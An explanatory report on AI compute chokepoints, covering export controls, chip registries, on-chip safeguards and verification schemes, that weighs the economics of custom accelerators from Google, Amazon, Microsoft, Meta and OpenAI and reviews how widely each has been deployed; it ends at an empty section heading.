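# Will compute chokepoints survive the spread of custom AI accelerators?

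## What is a compute chokepoint, and which policies depend on one?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and the hardware that supplies it. Most of that hardware consists of AI accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI models, chiefly multiplying very large tables of numbers, much faster than general-purpose processors. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Only a few companies can design a competitive accelerator, fewer can manufacture one, and a single company supplies one machine that the whole industry needs. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can control who gets the product.

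Governments already use chokepoints in AI. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced accelerators and the tools for making them. Researchers have proposed other policies that rely on the same narrow supply chain, from chip registries to treaties with inspections. Many of these proposals were developed while one company, Nvidia, designed the great majority of accelerators. Cloud companies, AI developers and carmakers now design their own, and how much that matters to a given policy depends on which stage of the supply chain it targets.

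### One accelerator, from design to data centre

An accelerator begins as a specification of how many multiplying units it will have, how much memory, and how fast it will exchange data with neighbouring chips. Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software, mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, to turn the specification into a layout of billions of transistors. To save time, they license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores from Arm. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes this process and notes that changing tools midway is hard because engineers must qualify the software, the block libraries and the factory's process together.

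The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. TSMC of Taiwan is the largest and makes most of the advanced accelerators. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, or fabs. The fab builds the circuit in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, printing patterns with light, etching them and depositing new material. It then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines for it. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA supply much of the other equipment, and Japanese firms supply many of the ultra-pure materials. If a fab lacks one essential type of machine, the others are of little use.

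A compute die sits idle while it waits for data, so accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks in a single unit. Most leading accelerators use TSMC's version of this step, CoWoS. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta and Wistron mount the packaged chips on boards and build them into servers. The servers go into data centres, along with a great deal of networking equipment. A few companies known as hyperscalers, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, operate many of the largest data centres.

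Nvidia performs few of these steps itself. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung as its foundries, the three HBM makers as its memory suppliers, CoWoS as its packaging technology, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test its products.

Nvidia and AMD sell merchant accelerators, chips they offer to any buyer. A custom accelerator is one that a company designs, or has another firm design, mainly for its own use, such as Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium or Microsoft's Maia. Most companies that want their own chip still depend on a design-services firm such as Broadcom or Marvell to turn the concept into a manufacturable design. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes Broadcom as a co-designer of proprietary chips with large data-centre operators, including Google. The distinction between merchant and custom is a matter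 of degree, because a cloud company can rent out time on a chip that it never sells.

A firm that starts designing a chip it used to buy is vertically integrating, or taking over a step in its supply chain. This changes who designs the chip but may leave the later steps unchanged. Marciniak warns buyers who want security of supply that a second chip designer adds little resilience if both designers depend on the same foundry, packaging line and memory maker. For a government that wants to keep its leverage, this shared dependence is reassuring.

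### Measuring a chokepoint

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all suppliers, in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A single supplier with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000, while four equal suppliers score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives proportionally more weight to larger firms, so a market of eleven suppliers, one with 90 per cent and ten with 1 per cent each, still scores 8,110. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, here about 1.2. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, roughly the level of five or six equal firms.

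Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to each layer of the AI supply chain and finds that it rises from 1,410 for cloud services to the maximum of 10,000 for EUV machines. A high score alone does not prove leverage, which also depends on how long customers need to qualify a substitute, how much stock they hold and how fast anyone can build new capacity.

Akimitsu calculates how a chokepoint can hurt buyers through price. For a producer that minimises its costs, a small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product by the same percentage multiplied by the input's share of total cost. If the input makes up 5 per cent of the cost, a 1 per cent rise in its price adds 0.05 per cent. China refines nearly all the world's gallium, but the metal accounts for so little of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise would barely affect that cost, so the danger is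 being unable to get any. Whole accelerators are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, and a dominant designer's prices reach its customers almost in full. Nvidia's position can therefore hurt buyers through price, while governments concerned about chokepoints care mostly about the power to withhold supply.

### The case for governing AI through compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) is the fullest statement of that idea. The paper, by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argues that compute is much easier to govern than the other inputs to an AI system, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. It gives four reasons.

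Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a building that uses so much power is hard to hide. An outsider who finds it still cannot tell what the chips are computing. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Its supply chain is concentrated, which strengthens the other three properties, since chips from few places are easier to count and to withhold.

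As evidence that the supply chain is concentrated, they listed TSMC's hold on manufacturing, ASML's on EUV machines, the small number of large cloud providers, and Nvidia's share of more than 90 per cent in the design of data-centre GPUs. They also conceded that these facts "could change over time" and that governability might change with them. Of these, custom accelerators mainly affect chip design. The other three properties hold for a TPU much as they do for an H100, since it also draws power, sits in somebody's building, and has a peak speed. Counting gets a little harder when the designs differ, so analysts convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same peak speed.

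Sastry and colleagues say that governing compute would give governments three capacities. Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI and on what scale. Allocation means steering who gets compute, for example through export controls or subsidised access for universities. Enforcement means stopping or punishing breaches of a rule, for instance by designing chips that cannot be connected in clusters above a certain size. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which measures would be wise, and they called hardware enforcement highly speculative. They also warned that compute governance could invade privacy and concentrate power, and proposed limiting it to data-centre AI chips, which by their estimate made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

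### Four purposes, and what each needs to be scarce

Visibility, allocation and enforcement describe what a government gains from a compute chokepoint. To judge what custom accelerators change, it is more useful to sort policies by purpose and ask whether each one depends on there being few chip designers, few factories or few chip owners. "Factories" here includes memory makers, packaging plants and the companies that equip them.

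| Purpose | Few factories | Few designers | Few owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying chips to a rival state | Essential | Convenient | Needed to stop remote rental |
| Seeing who holds large amounts of compute | Needed for a chip registry | Convenient | Essential for reporting by owners |
| Building safeguards into chips | Useful as a check | Essential, unless others can retrofit | Useful for retrofits |
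| Verifying an international agreement | Essential | Of little importance | Essential, counted in governments |

Policies that deny a rival advanced chips depend on controlling chip designers, foundries, toolmakers and the owners of chips. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. But a state that cannot buy from Nvidia can design its own chip and order it from a foundry, so a ban has to bind foundries as well. The US foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 therefore makes foundries presume that an advanced chip is export-controlled unless certain conditions are met. Toolmakers matter because a rival would need their machines to build fabs at home. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats the narrow supply chain as an asset to preserve, and recommends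 letting chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to comply with some future verification scheme. Controls also have to cover chip owners, because a rival's engineers can rent chips over the internet without importing any.

A government can track who holds compute by requiring each new accelerator to carry a unique identifier from the factory and recording every transfer in a registry, or by asking owners what they have. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, took the second approach. It required companies to report any cluster in one data centre with fast internal links and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, regardless of who designed the chips. Tracking is easier when one merchant seller dominates, because its sales records show roughly where the chips went, whereas a company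 that makes chips for itself leaves no such record. But the companies with the largest custom programmes are hyperscalers, which a regulator would want to question anyway.

Of these purposes, building safeguards into chips depends most on the designers. Such safeguards, called on-chip mechanisms, sit in the chip or its firmware and include usage meters and location checks. In a location check, the chip answers signals from servers at known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. The check fails if someone extracts the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity, so the design must also protect that key. Sastry and colleagues also describe a licence that a regulator would renew periodically through a system run by the chip's producer. Without renewal, the chip would slow down or stop. As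 long as Nvidia designs most accelerators, a government can obtain such features by persuading or compelling one firm. With ten designers, it would have to assess ten security systems, some of them designed by companies that also own the chips the safeguards are meant to restrain.

Governments could rely less on chip designers for hardware controls by regulating foundries or retrofitting existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that hardware controls are feasible because chip manufacturing is concentrated. A government could forbid foundries to produce chips without approved safeguards, though someone would still have to examine each design. For retrofitting, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that sits beside an existing accelerator and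 monitors it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. This kind of retrofit depends more on access to the chips than on their designer's cooperation, so it shifts some of the burden to the chips' owners.

Verifying an international agreement, such as a limit on the size of training runs, means giving each government good grounds to believe that the others are complying. Scher and Thiergart propose that verifiers track chips rather than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors would locate the chips at a starting date, through declarations and visits or by monitoring fabs, and then monitor them with cameras or on-chip checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a similar regime, in which every new chip covered by the rules would be observed from fabrication through testing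 and packaging to installation in a controlled facility.

Nvidia plays little part in such schemes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Nvidia's dominance as one sign of how narrow the supply chain is, but every monitoring point it proposes is elsewhere in the chain: memory production, logic fabrication, packaging, testing, server assembly, and the supply of EUV machines. It would identify AI chips by their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplication circuits, which TPUs and GPUs both have. Its weaknesses are that monitoring fabs does not cover existing chips, which inspectors have to find through declarations and visits, and that China is developing its own supply chain.

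That second gap puts two of the purposes in conflict. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls make verification easier because they leave fewer governments with enough compute to matter. Sastry and colleagues warn that the same controls give China a stronger motive to build a supply chain free of American involvement, and inspectors could enter the fabs in that chain only with Beijing's consent.

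## Why do companies that buy chips start designing them?

Export controls give Chinese firms an obvious reason to design their own accelerators. American cloud companies can buy whatever Nvidia will sell them, but they design their own too. Economists have studied this choice, which they call "make or buy", for most of a century. A company may make a product itself to avoid paying a supplier's profit margin or depending on that supplier, but either way it takes on the fixed cost of work the supplier already does. Designing AI chips is worth the cost if the buyer is very large, but for almost every buyer, owning a factory is far from worth it.

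### The seller's margin

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* that Nvidia keeps about 80 per cent of the price of its B200 accelerator after production costs, which implies a price of about $32,000. Memory accounts for $2,900 of the production cost and advanced packaging for $1,100, while the logic die, which does the arithmetic, makes up less than 15 per cent. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin was 74.9 per cent in the first quarter of fiscal year 2027, according to *FinanceHarness* (2026).

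A margin this large matters more when the buyer adds its own. Spengler (1950), in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy*, showed that two successive monopolists charge more and sell less than a single firm would, an effect economists call double marginalisation. Suppose customers will buy Q units of AI computing at a price P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to supply. A single firm that makes the chips and sells the computing earns (100 − Q − 20) × Q, which peaks at 1,600 when Q = 40 and the price is 60.

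Suppose a chip seller with costs of 20 per unit charges a cloud company w per unit. The cloud company has no other costs and can resell Q units at a price of 100 − Q. It earns (100 − Q − w) × Q, so it buys Q = (100 − w)/2. Knowing this, the chip seller picks the w that maximises (w − 20) × (100 − w)/2, which is 60. The cloud company buys 20 units and resells them at 80. The seller earns 800 and the cloud company 400, for a total of 1,200. Customers get half as much computing as they would if one company made the chips and sold the computing, and they pay a higher price.

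If the two firms merged, their combined profit would rise by 400. If the cloud company instead learned to make the chip itself at the same cost, its own profit would rise from 400 to 1,600, so it would spend up to 1,200 to learn how. Most of that gain would be profit taken from the seller, and the rest would come from serving customers better. Even a much worse chip, with a unit cost of 50, would be worth making, because the company would earn 625, more than the 400 it earns by buying chips.

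Kwoka and Slade (2020), in *Second Thoughts on Double Marginalization*, warn that competition authorities apply the textbook model too freely, and several of their objections carry over to chips. A contract can achieve the same result as a merger. In the example, the seller could charge 20 per unit plus a flat fee of between 800 and 1,200, leaving both firms at least as well off as before. Cloud companies buy in enormous volumes and can bargain for such terms, so Nvidia's high average margin is a better guide to what a buyer could capture than to how much output the industry loses. Kwoka and Slade also point out that removing a mark-up saves no labour or materials. In-house design uses extra engineers to avoid a payment. The model also assumes a monopoly at both stages, whereas cloud computing has several large sellers, so the second mark-up is probably thinner than in the example.

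A company that designs its own chip still pays other firms' margins. Epoch AI models the price Google pays for a TPU as production cost plus a profit for Broadcom, the design-services firm. The memory makers and the foundry charge their margins too. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, concludes that a custom chip can remove only the merchant chip seller's margin, and that the resulting advantage is at most 25 to 30 per cent of the cost of a new data centre equipped with merchant chips.

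### Depending on one seller

A buyer that accepts the margin might still worry about its position after committing to a seller. *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), explains when this worry should lead a firm to make rather than buy. Ordinary purchasing works well for generic goods. It works less well when buyer and seller invest in things that lose value outside their relationship, which Williamson calls asset specificity. No contract can foresee everything, so each side can reopen the terms once the other has invested, a danger economists call hold-up.

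Grossman and Hart (1986) argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that an owner has the residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If a publisher wants an extra print run that the contract does not mention, whoever owns the press decides. But a manager who loses control of a business to a new owner has less reason to build it up. An in-house chip team with a guaranteed customer may work less hard on the next generation than a merchant chipmaker that could lose the sale.

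A cloud company's main supplier-specific investment is the code its engineers tune to Nvidia's chips, which is worth less on any other chip. Nvidia makes no matching commitment because it can easily sell the chips to other customers, so the dependence is mostly one-sided. Williamson's theory is about mutual dependence, so it fits custom chips better. A design that Broadcom completes for one customer has no other buyer, and that customer cannot easily move it to another firm. Companies often handle this with long contracts. The Star's *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed one with Google and Broadcom.

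The evidence on hold-up is hard to interpret. *Vertical Integration and Market Structure* (Bresnahan and Levin, 2012) surveys it and describes the standard case, a coal-fired power station built beside a mine. Some owners buy the mine and others sign a long contract, but there is little evidence that the plants with their own mines do better. Economists still argue over whether hold-up explains why General Motors bought out Fisher Body, its supplier of car bodies, in 1926. Hold-up gives chip buyers a reason to want protection, but it does not determine whether they will design a chip or negotiate a better contract.

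Shortage gives buyers a stronger reason to design their own chips. When demand exceeds supply at the going price, the seller decides who gets the chips. Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, saw the same pressure in the United States around the Second World War, when price controls left buyers unable to get materials that were worth more to them than the legal price. Radio manufacturers began making cabinets, and steel firms began making fabricated products. Private cartels had a similar effect. When the Rhenish-Westphalian coal syndicate imposed stiffer prices and terms, large German customers, including the steelmaker Krupp, acquired their own mines. A Reuters report carried by WDEZ described Anthropic's plan to co-design chips amid a shortage. But an in-house chip still needs scarce manufacturing capacity and memory, so designing one helps only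 if Nvidia's allocation was the buyer's main constraint.

A buyer may also fear that the seller will favour its competitors. Rey and Tirole's *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2006) defines foreclosure as using control of a bottleneck to restrict output in another market, and explains why a dominant seller might do this. Take the same demand as before, with two competing cloud companies. The seller earns the most, 1,600, by selling 20 units to each company at 60 per unit. But once the first company has agreed, the seller can earn more by secretly selling the second 30 units. The market price then falls to 50, the seller earns 900 on the second deal instead of 800, and the first company has overpaid.

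Both buyers expect this and refuse to pay 60. If the deals are secret, each ends up buying about 27 units, the price settles near 47, and the seller earns roughly 1,420. The seller can get back to 1,600 by owning one of the cloud companies, or dealing exclusively with one, and refusing to supply the other. A cloud company that might be cut off has good reason to keep an alternative available, even a poor one. Rey and Tirole find that a seller will usually supply buyers who can turn to an inferior substitute, on terms good enough to keep them. An in-house chip can therefore be worth having as a bargaining threat even if its owner makes few of them.

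The same reasoning makes it awkward for a cloud company to sell its chips to rivals. Rey and Tirole give the example of AT&T, which separated its equipment business in 1995. It was about to compete with the regional telephone companies that bought much of the equipment, and they might otherwise have taken their orders elsewhere. Although Anthropic competes with Google in AI models, it plans to buy $36 billion worth of Google's AI chips, according to a report on Euronext. The scarcity of AI chips may outweigh the awkwardness of dealing with a rival.

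### How many chips pay for a design

Industry sources quoted by The Star put the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars. The report on Euronext adds that a viable chip can take a year or more and that each generation costs hundreds of millions, so the bill recurs. A buyer recovers it only through the saving on each chip:

N = F / (s × p − c)

N is the number of in-house chips needed to break even, F the cost of the design programme, p the price of a merchant chip, c the cost of an in-house chip, and s the share of a merchant chip's work that an in-house chip does.

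Epoch AI's estimate suggests a p of about $30,000. For s, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* projects that a first-generation custom chip will use 45 to 55 per cent of its memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, against 60 per cent for merchant chips. At equal bandwidth, the custom chip would therefore do 75 to 92 per cent of a merchant chip's work. This calculation assumes $12,000 for c, almost twice what a B200 costs to make, to leave room for the design-services firm's profit and for smaller orders. At the low end of s, each in-house chip replaces $22,500 worth of merchant hardware and saves $10,500, and the programme breaks even at about 48,000 chips.

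| Case | Gain per in-house chip | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $10,500 | 48,000 |
| In-house chip does 92 per cent of the work | $15,500 | 32,000 |
| Shortage makes each missing merchant chip worth $50,000 to the buyer | $25,500 | 20,000 |
| Every second design fails | $10,500 | 95,000 |
| Merchant cuts its price to $20,000 | $3,000 | 167,000 |
| Merchant cuts its price to $16,000 | None | No volume is enough |
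| Carmaker saves $200 a chip | $200 | 2.5 million |

For the biggest buyers the design cost hardly matters. A cost of half a billion dollars is 1.4 per cent of Anthropic's planned purchase of Google chips, so even a small saving on orders of that size would cover it. Whether designing a chip makes sense for these buyers depends on how good it turns out to be. A company that needs only 10,000 accelerators would have to save $50,000 on each to recover the same cost, which is more than the merchant charges per chip.

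The carmaker's figure is illustrative, based on the same design cost and a much cheaper chip. On those assumptions, a carmaker would struggle to justify its own chip on purchase price alone. The carmaker would need millions of vehicles or some other benefit, such as a chip that fits its driving software better or draws less power.

### Why the same arithmetic stops short of a factory

A buyer that saves money by designing its own chips usually would not save more by manufacturing them too, and Stigler's paper explains why. He treats a firm as a bundle of operations, each with its own costs. Some operations get cheaper per unit as volume grows. In a young industry nobody is large enough to specialise in one of these, so every firm does it for itself. As the industry grows, a specialist can combine many customers' orders, reach a scale that none of them could reach alone, and charge less than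 they would spend doing the work themselves. Stigler therefore expected growing industries to split into specialised firms.

His own figures offered modest support. Between 1919 and 1937 the share of surveyed American manufacturers that owned plants at successive stages of production fell from 13 to 10 per cent. Later work is less favourable to his view. Bresnahan and Levin cite a 1984 study by Levy in which industries with faster-growing demand were more integrated, but they caution that such comparisons are weak evidence because industries differ in so many other ways.

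Chipmaking fits Stigler's theory much better than manufacturing as a whole does. Bresnahan and Levin describe how a standard interface between design software and manufacturing let some firms design chips and others make them. A factory is enormous and many chips have short production runs, so it pays to make many companies' chips in one place. Their exception was Intel, which sold enough processors to run its own factories and develop its designs and manufacturing processes together.

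Accelerator buyers are far from that position. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die accounts for less than $960 of the cost of a B200. If an advanced fab cost $20 billion and then made dies at no further cost, its owner would still need about 21 million accelerators to recover the money, more than 400 times the break-even volume for a design. Spending on wafers, staff and replacement machines would push the number far higher. Memory costs at least three times as much per accelerator as the logic die, so a company that integrated further just to save money would be unlikely to start with a logic fab.

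Specialists also do much of the design work. Broadcom is a design partner for both OpenAI and Google, and has a fifth custom-chip customer that it does not name, according to The Next Web (2026). Its AI revenue, which includes networking parts, reached $10.8 billion in one quarter, according to *FinanceHarness*. So even a company that "designs its own chip" usually takes over only part of the job. A newcomer can hire a specialist for almost every step. Such specialists do not always emerge in other industries, because coordination failures can keep an industry from dividing its work efficiently, as Fontenay and Hogendorn found in a formal version of Stigler's argument.

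Customers of a foundry that sells no chips of its own need not fear that it will favour its own products over theirs, a further advantage that follows from Rey and Tirole's AT&T example. Samsung and Intel make chips for others but also sell their own, so a rival designer has more reason to hesitate before using their foundries.

Anthropic, the newest entrant, has so far followed the pattern of designing chips without owning a factory. In August 2026 it said it was hiring engineers to co-design chips. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) names Samsung as the reported manufacturer, though Anthropic has not said whether it plans to make the chips. The strongest reason for a designer to own a factory is secure supply, which also led German steelmakers into coal. If the foundries rather than Nvidia are short of capacity, a designer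 may want its own factory even if it loses money on every die. That would explain why Tesla has talked of building one.

### What pulls buyers back to the merchant

The break-even formula leaves out the cost of everything around the chip. If an in-house chip does 75 per cent of the work of a merchant chip, a company needs four in-house chips to replace three merchant ones, and it has to house, connect and power the fourth. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that rival chips would be too expensive to use even if they were free, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Every data centre has a fixed supply of electricity, so its income depends on how much output it gets from each watt.

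A site with enough power for 10,000 merchant chips could produce output worth $400 million a year with chips that cost $300 million. If the company instead filled the site with free chips that produced half as much per watt, it would lose $200 million of output a year. After eighteen months, the lost output would be worth more than the company had saved on chips.

Huang has an obvious interest in this argument, which depends on a large gap in efficiency. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Costs Twice As Much As Google And Amazon’s Custom AI* reports Morgan Stanley's estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs twice as much to build with Nvidia's Blackwell chips as with Google's or Amazon's, but that Nvidia's chips deliver two to eight times the performance per watt. Together, these figures imply that a unit of computing costs one to four times as much on a custom chip as on a Blackwell. However,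 the bank uses peak arithmetic speed, which overstates the performance of chips that spend much of their time waiting for memory. Google and Amazon also know their own costs and keep ordering custom chips, so either the real gap is smaller or they value supply and bargaining power enough to pay the difference.

Part of the gap comes from software. Nvidia's customers have years of code written for its chips. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* expects a first custom chip to make less use of its memory, and the main reason is immature software. A cloud company can spread the work of rewriting code over a few very large models that it runs itself. This is much harder with outside customers, because they bring their own code.

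Nvidia can also respond by cutting its prices. At $16,000 a chip, buyers in the base case would save nothing by designing their own at any volume, and Nvidia would still keep a 60 per cent margin on a production cost of $6,400. But cutting the price to that level for every customer would cost Nvidia $14 billion in revenue for every million chips it sells. Discounts for the few buyers that could credibly design their own chips would cost much less, and those buyers can get them without ever finishing a chip. Nvidia's margins show no sign of a general price cut. *Photons = Tokens* identifies a different limit on Nvidia's prices, which is that each new generation has to be cheap enough to persuade customers to replace older Nvidia chips that still work.

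Some chip projects fail, as when Tesla disbanded the team behind its Dojo training chip in August 2025. If every second project fails, the base case needs about 95,000 chips to cover the cost of both the failed project and the successful one. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* estimates the cost per petabyte of memory traffic for a newcomer that builds a data centre around its own first chip. The cost is about $0.072 if the chip is well executed, and $0.105 or more if it is late or has poor software. The expected cost is $0.082, roughly the same as with merchant chips. By this estimate, an average newcomer saves nothing and needs some other reason to design its own chip.

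Most companies hedge by designing some of their chips and buying the rest. Stigler expected much the same of a firm whose own costs rise with volume. According to WDEZ, Anthropic says it will keep using hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD alongside any chips it designs.

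## How much AI computing runs on cloud companies' own chips?

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all design accelerators, and all still use Nvidia's. By the end of 2025, only Google and Amazon had installed millions of their own chips. Meta had installed hundreds of thousands, Microsoft had just started again after a failed first chip, and OpenAI had installed none. Custom chips will probably go into a little over a quarter of the AI servers shipped in 2026. Their share of spending is smaller, and their share of computing power is harder to estimate.

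### Google's TPU

Google has the oldest programme. *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026) traces the TPU back to an in-house chip of 2015. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the architecture, Broadcom turns it into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, and Google buys the finished chips from Broadcom. The seventh generation, TPUv7 or Ironwood, reached cloud customers in preview in November 2025. Epoch AI estimates that each chip costs Broadcom $4,600 to $5,500 to produce and that Broadcom's gross margin is about 60 per cent, so Google pays around $12,000.

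Google has since looked for a cheaper partner. For the eighth generation it kept Broadcom on the training chip and gave the inference chip, which runs finished models, to MediaTek of Taiwan. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) put MediaTek's move to high-volume production about a year behind schedule. That is the main delay on record for Google's TPU programme. Epoch AI found that production usually switches from one TPU to its successor with little overlap.

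Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and also uses the chips to serve them. Very few other custom chips do both jobs for leading models.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and built its accelerators around that team. Marvell and Alchip help design the chips, and TSMC makes them. The early chips, Inferentia and the first Trainium, add little to the total because each has about 30 per cent of the peak speed of Trainium2, which followed in late 2024. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed".

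Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 60 to 90 per cent of all Trainium2 capacity, and that two campuses built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about a million of the chips at the end of 2025. Amazon has since found a second large customer in OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists a deal to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

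Trainium3, which Amazon released in December 2025, is about twice as fast as Trainium2. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) found that it delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 in tests on the InferenceX benchmark. Software used to be a harder problem than hardware, but coding agents are making it easier. Amazon now has a tool that converts programs written in PyTorch, the most popular AI framework, into Trainium instructions. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) describes how Reactor, a start-up, began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents. Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware.

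### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft unveiled its first accelerator, Maia 100, in 2023. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft had reportedly designed it more for image processing than for generative AI, and the chip never ran production AI services at scale. Its successor, Maia 200, arrived about six months late. OpenAI, whose models Microsoft hosts, had asked for design changes that made the chip unstable in simulation, and Microsoft's chip team was losing people. In the meantime, Microsoft's AI services ran on chips from Nvidia and AMD.

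In January 2026, Microsoft began using Maia 200, its own chip, which TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process. In *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, Dighe and Levin (2026), who lead the chip's engineering, call it Microsoft's first chip built specifically for inference. Microsoft says it delivers 30 per cent more performance per dollar than the best hardware the company already owned. Its early uses included running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

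In October 2026 Microsoft committed to deploying many more of its Maia chips. *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that from 2027 Maia will be the main hardware for running AI across Microsoft's products, with enough chips to draw several gigawatts. *Microsoft makes 'biggest bet yet' on its own silicon* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the next version, Maia 300, will start rolling out that year. A Maia 200 draws up to 750 watts, and the rest of the data centre typically needs about as much power again. At that rate one gigawatt would run about 670,000 chips, with the combined peak speed of 1.7 million H100s. Several gigawatts would put Maia on a similar scale to Trainium. Microsoft has not yet run Maia chips at anything near that scale, so there is some reason to doubt the plan until the chips are in place.

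### Meta's MTIA

Meta announced its chip programme, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), in 2023. *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) says the chips mainly run the ranking and recommendation models behind Meta's ads and feeds, which are much smaller than those behind leading chatbots. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips for this work. In 2024 it spent about $987 million with Broadcom, its design partner, roughly an eighth of what Google spent. MTIA 300, which Krishnamurthy and Bland (2026) present in *MTIA 300* as Meta's first training chip, also handles ranking and recommendation.

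Meta's first large push into generative AI with its own chips is planned for 2027. *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account. TSMC delivered the first twelve samples of MTIA 450, code-named Arke, on 1 September 2026, and they performed within 2 to 3 per cent of simulations. Meta expects months of debugging and wants the chip in its data centres in the first half of 2027. It plans to follow it with MTIA 500, code-named Astrid, at the end of that year.

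Two other projects have stopped. *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung* (Farooqui, 2026) relays Korean reports that Samsung's chip-design division suspended work on a custom chip at Meta's request. Nobody has explained why. Meta also cancelled Olympus, a training and inference chip planned for 2028 or 2029. Yee Jiun Song, a Meta engineering vice-president, told 杨's outlet that paying about 30 per cent more for a chip that did both jobs would be unacceptable at a scale of several gigawatts.

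Without Olympus, Meta depends on other companies' chips to train its largest models. In February 2026 it agreed to buy "millions" of Nvidia chips, and it also uses Google's. Meta has committed to a little over one gigawatt of its own chips for the twelve months from September 2026. The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) gives its overall goal as 14 gigawatts by 2027, so the new chips would supply perhaps 7 or 8 per cent.

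### OpenAI's Jalapeño

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with Broadcom to build 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators over several years. OpenAI presented the first of them, an inference chip called Jalapeño, in June 2026. The chip went from design to production in nine months, partly because OpenAI used its own models to speed up the engineering. In late October OpenAI still expected to deploy the first chips before the end of the year.

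In the meantime, OpenAI is buying from several other suppliers. Parekh lists AMD, Amazon and the start-up Cerebras among them, and Nvidia's chief executive has written that OpenAI committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. Jalapeño would have to reach several gigawatts to noticeably change that mix.

Apart from Google's and Amazon's, cloud companies' own chips mainly do inference. That is still a large market, since Deloitte projected that inference would make up two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026. But a company such as Meta can move most of its everyday work to its own chips and still need Nvidia or Google to train its next big model.

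### Counting chips that nobody sells

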